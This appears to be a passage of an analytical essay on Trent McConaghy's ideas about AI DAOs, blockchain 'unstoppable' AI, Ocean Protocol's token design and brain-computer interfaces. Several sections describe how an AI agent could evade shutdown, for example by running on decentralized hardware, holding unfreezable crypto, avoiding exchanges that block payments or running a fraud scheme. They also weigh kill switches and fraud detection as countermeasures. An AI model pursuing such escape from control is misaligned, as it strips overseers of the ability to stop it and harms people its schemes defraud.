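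An AI model would be easier to stop than Bitcoin. Bitcoin's machines all do the same job, so the network can lose any of them, but a large model has to run in full somewhere. Developers are working on this problem. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes the Oasis Protocol, which uses smart contracts to connect cryptocurrency accounts to AI agents on decentralized, protected hardware.

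Money is another weak point, because Tether and Circle, the companies that issue the largest dollar-pegged tokens, can freeze them. An art-selling program that kept its savings in such tokens would give the issuer a way to stop it. Marino and Juels write that nobody can freeze an account on a blockchain, which holds for bitcoin and ether but not for these tokens.

### How Ethereum reversed the theft

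The blockchain's community has the most power, and Ethereum's community used it in July 2016. The rules for splitting from The DAO stopped the thief from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. In that time, Ethereum's developers wrote software to move the ether to a refund contract, where The DAO's token holders could claim it. Most of the people running Ethereum's computers installed the software, so the thief lost the money.

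McConaghy explained this procedure, called a hard fork, in his interview on The Jim Rutt Show, using Bitcoin as the example. Somebody writes new software that keeps the existing records but changes the rules, and tries to persuade everyone else to run it. If only some of them agree, the blockchain splits in two. He considered such splits healthy, but said that hard forks are painful to organise and that a community can manage one only every few months.

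Ethereum did split, because opponents of the reversal continued the old blockchain as Ethereum Classic, on which the thief kept the money. According to Kolber, some of them argued that the thief had only used the contract as its code allowed. Kolber described a lasting rift and doubted that a community would agree so readily again. The split also left Ethereum Classic, the smaller blockchain, with less computing power to protect it. In January 2019 an attacker gained a majority of that power and spent the same coins twice.

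The reversal shows that people can change a blockchain, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The victims were known, a large share of Ethereum's users had lost money, and the ether was not moved for weeks. An AI DAO might spend its money within minutes. It might also have satisfied customers, who would oppose a fork to shut it down.

Ethereum's community later made a larger change by switching to proof of stake. Under this system, participants secure the network by putting down deposits, which they lose if they break the rules, instead of by burning electricity. In the interview, Rutt complained that running Bitcoin cost about 5 percent of its market value each year. McConaghy agreed that it was grossly inefficient and said that people were reluctant to change it because so many already relied on it. He put his hopes in proof-of-stake blockchains, which he expected to mature within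 two or three years.

Ethereum switched to proof of stake in September 2022, when people replaced an objective function that rewarded using electricity. According to the IEA, Ethereum had used about a third as much electricity as Bitcoin in 2019. Neumueller's research centre at Cambridge has since put its consumption at 7.87 gigawatt-hours a year, less than a thousandth of its earlier level. Bitcoin's community could make the same change, but so far it has not wanted to. Both cases fit the distinction that the University of Sydney's *The blockchain paradox* (2016) draws between enforcing rules, which a blockchain can do automatically, and making them.

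### The case against an off switch

People can have a reason to build a system without an off switch, even though one is useful. *The Siren Song* (Werbach, 2020) compares blockchain users to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Users likewise give up the power to change the records later, because if one person kept that power, everyone else would have to trust that person not to abuse it.

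The drawback is that nobody can easily correct a mistake. Werbach concluded that this makes catastrophe possible unless people stay involved, and he recommended building human decisions into several layers of a blockchain and its applications. He also noted that immutability is a matter of degree. On Bitcoin, a record becomes less likely to change over time, but the chance never reaches zero.

McConaghy told Rutt that he planned to keep an off switch for Ocean Protocol at first and remove it later. Five people held keys, and any three could change most of the software. They would give up control in stages as the system became stable, until a hard fork was the only way to change it. This plan lets the developers fix early bugs, but it is strange coming from someone who had warned the year before about optimisers with badly chosen objectives. Some faults in an objective function appear only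 after a system has grown large, and by then Ocean's developers would have given up the keys.

Rutt did not press him on this. By 2019 McConaghy was speaking of Bitcoin less as a threat than as a model. He said it had got tens of thousands of people to work towards one objective, and other blockchains could do the same for objectives that benefit society. He still called Bitcoin a life form that is very hard to kill, and added that hacking attempts had made it stronger because people fixed the bugs. Those repairs are further evidence that Bitcoin depends on people.

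### Could a state punish an AI?

Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, welcomed the prospect of AIs that no government controls. In *Moai*, a 2023 essay published by BitMEX, he argued that states enforce their laws through the threat of violence, which doesn't work on an AI with copies on computers in many countries, so such an AI has no reason to obey the law. Investors therefore can't rely on a court to make it keep its promises, and will give it money only if smart contracts enforce the terms. He concluded that AIs will organise themselves as DAOs.

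McConaghy's example is PoetAI, a program that writes poems for money. It sells a fifth of its tokens to investors, and a smart contract pays three quarters of the profits to token holders. If PoetAI breaks the terms of a loan, the contract automatically transfers some of PoetAI's tokens to the lenders.

That penalty undermines Hayes's argument. If losing tokens gives PoetAI a reason to keep its promises, then taking an AI's property can punish it, and a state can do that wherever it can reach the property. A state can also punish the people who host the program. The smart contract also cannot enforce everything in the deal. Hayes says that lenders would receive the proceeds from selling PoetAI's data if the business failed, but the data is stored on ordinary computers, and someone would have to hand it over. He also had a commercial interest in the idea, since he predicted that wide belief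 in it would make the price of ether rise sharply.

Marino and Juels start from similar facts and see a danger. They group the new risks under three headings: autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Broadly, people may be unable to stop an AI agent that uses cryptocurrency, they may not know who is behind it, and smart contracts will carry out its deals without human help. The harm could come from an error, a criminal who uses the agent, or an agent that pursues the wrong goal. In one of their examples, someone tells an agent to increase its holdings, and it sets up a fraudulent investment scheme. They argue that if the scheme and the agent both ran on decentralized computers, there would be no way in principle to take down either.

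This is McConaghy's first premise applied to a far more capable optimiser than Bitcoin. Marino and Juels add that money helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different objectives might all try to acquire it. They do not claim that people would be powerless. Exchanges and companies that hold customers' keys can block suspicious payments, although a capable agent might learn to avoid those services.

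They propose research on four safeguards:

- testing what AI agents can do with blockchains
- building protections into an agent before it gets access to cryptocurrency
- putting kill switches in agents, in their smart contracts or in both
- extending the systems that detect cryptocurrency fraud so that they also look for rogue AI

A kill switch has to be written into a smart contract from the start, because nobody can add one once the code is fixed. It also brings back the problem Werbach described, since users must trust whoever controls the switch. A developer who wants an unstoppable AI will leave out both the switch and the built-in protections. Fraud detection is the only one of the four that doesn't need the developer's cooperation, but finding a rogue program's account doesn't stop the program. Someone still has to refuse its money, most likely at the exchanges.

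## How far the idea shaped Ocean Protocol

When McConaghy warned in 2018 that Bitcoin was out of control, he had already spent months designing a token for Ocean Protocol that would work on the same principle. Ocean would pay people to share data rather than to solve puzzles. He moved from AI DAOs to Ocean through an argument about what AI companies lack.

### From self-owning AI to shared data

In his December 2016 article *Blockchains for Artificial Intelligence*, McConaghy considered how AI could use three features of blockchains. Organizations might pool their data under shared control, because none would have to trust a rival to run the database. Permanent records could show which data went into a model. Datasets and trained models could become tradable assets that people license or sell on exchanges. AI DAOs come after these uses, as the oddest item on the list. In the abstract of his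 2017 talk on PyVideo, he called audit trails "mundane yet useful" and AI that owns itself "almost unreasonable".

The case for pooling data is that a model with more examples usually makes fewer mistakes. If ten banks have each seen 200 cases of a rare kind of fraud, together they have 2,000. In the simplest statistical models, the error from having too few examples shrinks with the square root of their number, so ten times the data removes about two thirds of it. This only works if the banks record fraud in the same way and face the same kinds of fraud. In a slide for a European Space Agency event, Ocean Protocol (2018) promised "1000% less error" from 1,000 times more data. Error cannot fall by more than 100 percent, and under the square-root rule it would fall by about 97 percent.

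McConaghy described how Ocean began in a 2017 essay for the project's blog, *From AI to Blockchain to Data*, which Brave New Coin republished. The essay devotes one paragraph to AI DAOs. In mid-2016, over drinks, he and two friends, Simon de la Rouviere and Greg McMullen, began to imagine what would happen if somebody released an AI onto Ethereum. He and de la Rouviere both wrote articles about it. McConaghy then asked himself "what other ways might blockchain help AI?" and found a surprising number of answers, which kept leading him back to data.

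The rest of the essay is about who has data and who can use it. Many large companies had plenty of data but didn't know how to sell it, while startups had the skills to use data but didn't have any. Google, Facebook and a few others had both. McConaghy thought their advantage lay in the data rather than the algorithms, and that a marketplace would let everyone else catch up.

McConaghy also had business reasons. His company had been building a blockchain database since 2015, and a data marketplace would give the database a use. In May 2017, the company announced a prototype marketplace for data from self-driving cars, which it had built with Toyota Research Institute. Early that year, the chief executive of DEX, a startup in Singapore, had approached McConaghy. DEX already ran a data marketplace, but its growth had stalled because customers worried about who controlled the data, a problem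 that didn't depend on the idea of an AI that owns itself.

### A protocol under many marketplaces

The team first considered a single decentralized marketplace, then decided to build a layer that many marketplaces could share. Ocean Protocol Foundation's *A Decentralized Data Exchange Protocol to Unlock Data for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) sets out the plan. The network stores a description of each dataset, a link to it, and its owner and licence details. The data itself can stay behind the owner's firewall.

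A hospital, for example, could publish a set of scans once, and both a medical research marketplace and a general one could list it. A startup that wanted the scans would pay in Ocean's token, perhaps through a marketplace that accepted ordinary money and converted it. "Keepers", who run the network's computers, would earn tokens for good service and pay penalties for bad service. The foundation also wanted a "commons" of free data, where token rewards matter most because free data brings in no sales revenue.

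One weak point in the plan is that a blockchain can stop someone from spending the same token twice but can't stop a buyer from copying downloaded data. Ocean Protocol Foundation was therefore wrong to write that blockchain technology "removes the possibility of infinite reproducibility" in data and algorithms. Ocean later added Compute-to-Data, a feature that runs the buyer's program where the data is stored and returns only the results. The foundation described it in an October 2020 white paper as a way to sell access to private data that never leaves the owner's premises.

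### Rewards for useful data

McConaghy called the design and testing of token rewards "token engineering". He wanted to approach it as he had approached chip design, by writing down the objective and constraints, trying existing solutions, and inventing a new one only if they failed. In *Token Engineering Pt III*, he admits that the team didn't begin this way. In May 2017 they were trying out existing designs without a stated goal. They later concluded that a plain marketplace didn't need its own token, and that it didn't help the data commons either.

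They eventually settled on the objective function of maximizing the supply of relevant AI data and services, then tested designs against it in thought experiments. Two of the building blocks were token-curated registries and curation markets. A token-curated registry is a list of approved entries, on which people stake tokens to support or challenge an entry. In a curation market, people stake tokens on the datasets they expect to become popular.

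| Design | Why the team rejected it |
|---|---|
| Marketplace alone | No reward for free data |
| Registry of approved participants | Lets in spam data |
| Registry of approved datasets | Cannot handle "data escapes" |
| Both registries | Cannot tell relevant data from data that is merely not spam |
| Registry of participants, curation market for datasets | No reward for making the data available |

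Their solution was to keep the last design and pay only those who both bet on a dataset and proved that they had delivered it on request. An Ocean presentation hosted by JERICO-RI, a European network of coastal observatories, contains the formula:

*E*(*R*ᵢⱼ) ∝ log₁₀(*S*ᵢⱼ) × log₁₀(*D*ⱼ) × *T* × *R*ᵢ

The left side is the reward participant *i* can expect from dataset *j*. *S*ᵢⱼ is the participant's stake in the dataset, which McConaghy called the dataset's predicted popularity. *D*ⱼ is its proven popularity, taken here as the number of deliveries. *T* is the number of tokens the network pays out in the period, and *R*ᵢ is a correction that guards against one attack.

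Suppose the network pays out 800 tokens, *R*ᵢ is 1 for everyone, and there are only two participants.

| Participant | Stake (log) | Deliveries (log) | Score | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 1,000 (3) | 100 (2) | 6 | 600 |
| Ben | 100 (2) | 10 (1) | 2 | 200 |

The rewards are averages because Ocean planned to pay them by lottery, as Bitcoin does. Mia would have a 75 percent chance of winning all 800 tokens. The network would avoid sending many small payments, but each person's income would be unpredictable.

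The logarithms limit the advantage of wealth. If Ben stakes ten times as much, his score rises only from 2 to 3 and his expected reward from 200 to 267. But anyone who can pose as several people can earn more. If Mia divides her 1,000 tokens among ten accounts, and each can deliver the data, each account scores 4. Her total rises to 40 and her expected reward to 762. A Bitcoin miner gains nothing by dividing computing power among accounts, because Bitcoin's rewards are proportional to computing power. Ocean's design therefore relied heavily on the registry of participants to keep out fake accounts.

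The formula puts into practice McConaghy's view that tokens pay people to pursue whatever objective a designer chooses. Ocean called this the "super power" of blockchain in its slides for the space agency event. His model was Bitcoin. He used a forecast of its electricity use as a warning in *Can Blockchains Go Rogue?*, but in *Token Engineering Pt III* he used it mainly to show how well the incentives worked, though he added that not all of it was good.

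Ocean's objective has the flaw McConaghy warned about elsewhere. He wanted relevant data but had no objective way to measure quality, so the formula rewards popularity. A dataset on a rare disease that one laboratory orders once in the period earns nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, even though it might be the most useful dataset on the network. The flaw would waste less electricity than Bitcoin's, since staking tokens and delivering files uses little.

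Ocean later changed the design. By 2020 it had a "Data Farming" program to reward the supply of data, and the white paper set aside 51 percent of all Ocean tokens for network rewards. Ocean Protocol Foundation's *Tools for the Web3 Data Economy* (2022) describes separate tokens for each data service, with one representing the copyright and others serving as licences to use the service. People used Ocean's original token to pay for data services and to vote until 2024, but Ocean Protocol's current documentation says that it has "no intended utility value" and is not a reward token.

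### Influence or a shared author

McConaghy connected Ocean directly with AI DAOs in *Nature 2.0*. He wrote, in explaining how the machines would come about, that teams were already building decentralized systems to support "agents". In the passage that P2P Foundation reproduces, he lists his own team's work at Ocean alongside PolkaDot, SingularityNET and Fetch.ai. The connection makes sense because a self-driving taxi could buy traffic data on Ocean and sell its camera recordings there.

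But only weeks earlier, McConaghy (2018) had described Ocean at the Infoshare conference without mentioning agents that own anything. According to the abstract, a small number of organizations have both data and AI, and Ocean would help to supply everyone else. The Ocean Protocol Foundation gives the same reason on its website, where it calls the control held by a handful of organizations "a danger to a free and open society" and says it wants to return power to the owners of data.

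The 2017 plan says very little about machines. It lets data owners decide "who (or what)" gets access and allows for trade between machines, but the customers it expects are individuals, companies and governments. It also lists regulators among the seven groups the network needs, and says that working with them will make people more willing to contribute. This suggests that the network was not designed as a home for programs that nobody can turn off.

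Several people were involved in both projects. De la Rouviere, who was there when the AI DAO idea came up, is one of Ocean's advisers, and the foundation credits him as a pioneer of the curation markets and registries that Ocean's early design used. Another adviser, Jason Teutsch, founded TrueBit, the service that was supposed to check ArtDAO's computations. This overlap shows that the ideas circulated in one group of friends and colleagues, but not that the curation markets came from AI DAOs. Those markets would work just as well if every participant were human.

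The texts establish only a limited influence. By McConaghy's own account, thinking about AI DAOs made him look for other ways to combine AI and blockchains, and the search led him to data. By 2018 he regarded Ocean as something that autonomous agents could use. His account comes from an essay promoting a new project, where a neat personal story helps, but he had little reason to invent the episode. The customers, the database and the concern about data monopolies all had other origins. Ocean's structure was closer to Buterin's original DAO than to an AI DAO, because a program at its center pays people to do the work.

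Ocean came closest to the 2016 idea with Predictoor, which it launched in 2023. Users run AI bots that earn money for good predictions. The bots are at the edges of the system, where McConaghy had placed The DAO's voting bots, but the earnings go to the people who run them.

Ocean also joined Fetch.ai and SingularityNET in the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance. The alliance's founding statement, *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (March 2024), promised an alternative to big technology companies and a single token for all three projects. Ocean left on 9 October 2025. According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, Ocean said it wanted independent funding and a way to reduce the supply of its own token. The board of the Superintelligence Alliance accused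 Ocean of an apparent breach of contract. The founding statement mentions autonomous agents but not AI DAOs, which are also absent from the board's reply and from Ocean's reasons as reported by The Block.

### Brains that compete with superintelligence

McConaghy kept thinking about AI that people cannot switch off. In early 2024 he published an essay on "bci/acc", short for brain-computer interface accelerationism, and discussed it on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 222*). He expected artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at most tasks, within three to ten years, and thought it would consult people no more than people consult ants. He said he had first published on brain-computer interfaces as a response to this prospect in 2016, the year of *AI DAOs*, without drawing much attention to it.

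McConaghy rejected most of the alternatives. He argued that slowing AI down fails if a single country or company refuses, and he opposed letting AI replace humanity because he wanted humanity to keep a role. He had more sympathy for speeding up and giving everyone powerful AI, so that many systems keep each other in check. Pulling the plug wouldn't work, he said, because a superintelligence would already have spread itself across many computers, like Bitcoin. He thought better security wouldn't help either, because people can be tricked. His example was the hacker Kevin Mitnick, who got into computer systems by telling sympathetic strangers that he had an emergency.

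McConaghy proposed connecting brains to computer hardware. A chip can store and process far more than a brain, but speech and typing are too slow to use it fully. A faster connection would let the brain use the chip as an extension of itself and correct it constantly, which he compared with training an AI on human feedback, one person at a time. Elon Musk's company Neuralink is starting with surgical implants. McConaghy was also interested in starting instead with headsets and glasses that millions of people might buy. Users' demand for better performance would then gradually make implants acceptable.

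Rutt found the products "a bit hand wavy". He doubted that anyone would wear a device on their face to send text messages slowly, and thought it would have to be about five times better than a phone. McConaghy agreed that it would need a large advantage and said he didn't know which use would succeed. He also wrongly gave Stephen Hawking as an example of someone who had typed his books with sensors that read brain signals. Hawking used a hand switch and later a cheek muscle.

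A faster connection might not be enough, because an AI without a brain attached can use the same chips and never has to wait for a person. In his slides for a talk, *bci/acc*, McConaghy expects the hardware to end up doing far more of the thinking than the brain, and eventually all of it. He assures the audience that "it's all still you", arguing that a bicycle or a keyboard also becomes part of its user. But a bicycle has no goals of its own. If the hardware does nearly all the thinking, the person's wishes may have little influence on the result, which is what the proposal was supposed to prevent.

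The slides date from around the end of 2023, since they list Apple's Vision Pro headset as coming in early 2024. They repeat the central claim of the AI DAO essays, that nobody can unplug an AI on a decentralized network. They call smart contracts, prediction feeds and AI agents "sovereign", though a contract qualifies only if nobody governs it. McConaghy's shorter version, *A solarpunk future from today's AI, blockchain, and brain technologies*, also ends by predicting that superintelligence "will be sovereign".

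In McConaghy's 2018 argument, a stupid but dangerous program needed people to put it on a blockchain. In the later slides, the AI is smart enough to escape by itself. One slide reads, "It's smart, so it's decentralized, so you can't unplug." The step from smart to decentralized needs more support than the slides give it, since even a clever AI has to find other computers powerful enough to run it.

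He also extended the idea of sovereignty to people. If thoughts pass through a computer, whoever runs it could read or change them, so he wants people to store and process their thoughts on decentralized networks under their own cryptographic keys. His slogan, "Not your keys, not your thoughts", is adapted from a saying about bitcoin. In the long run he expects human and artificial minds to live side by side on blockchains. The case for brain-computer interfaces doesn't depend on blockchains, and in another version of the talk, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he dropped the separate part on them and kept the parts on AI and human superintelligence.
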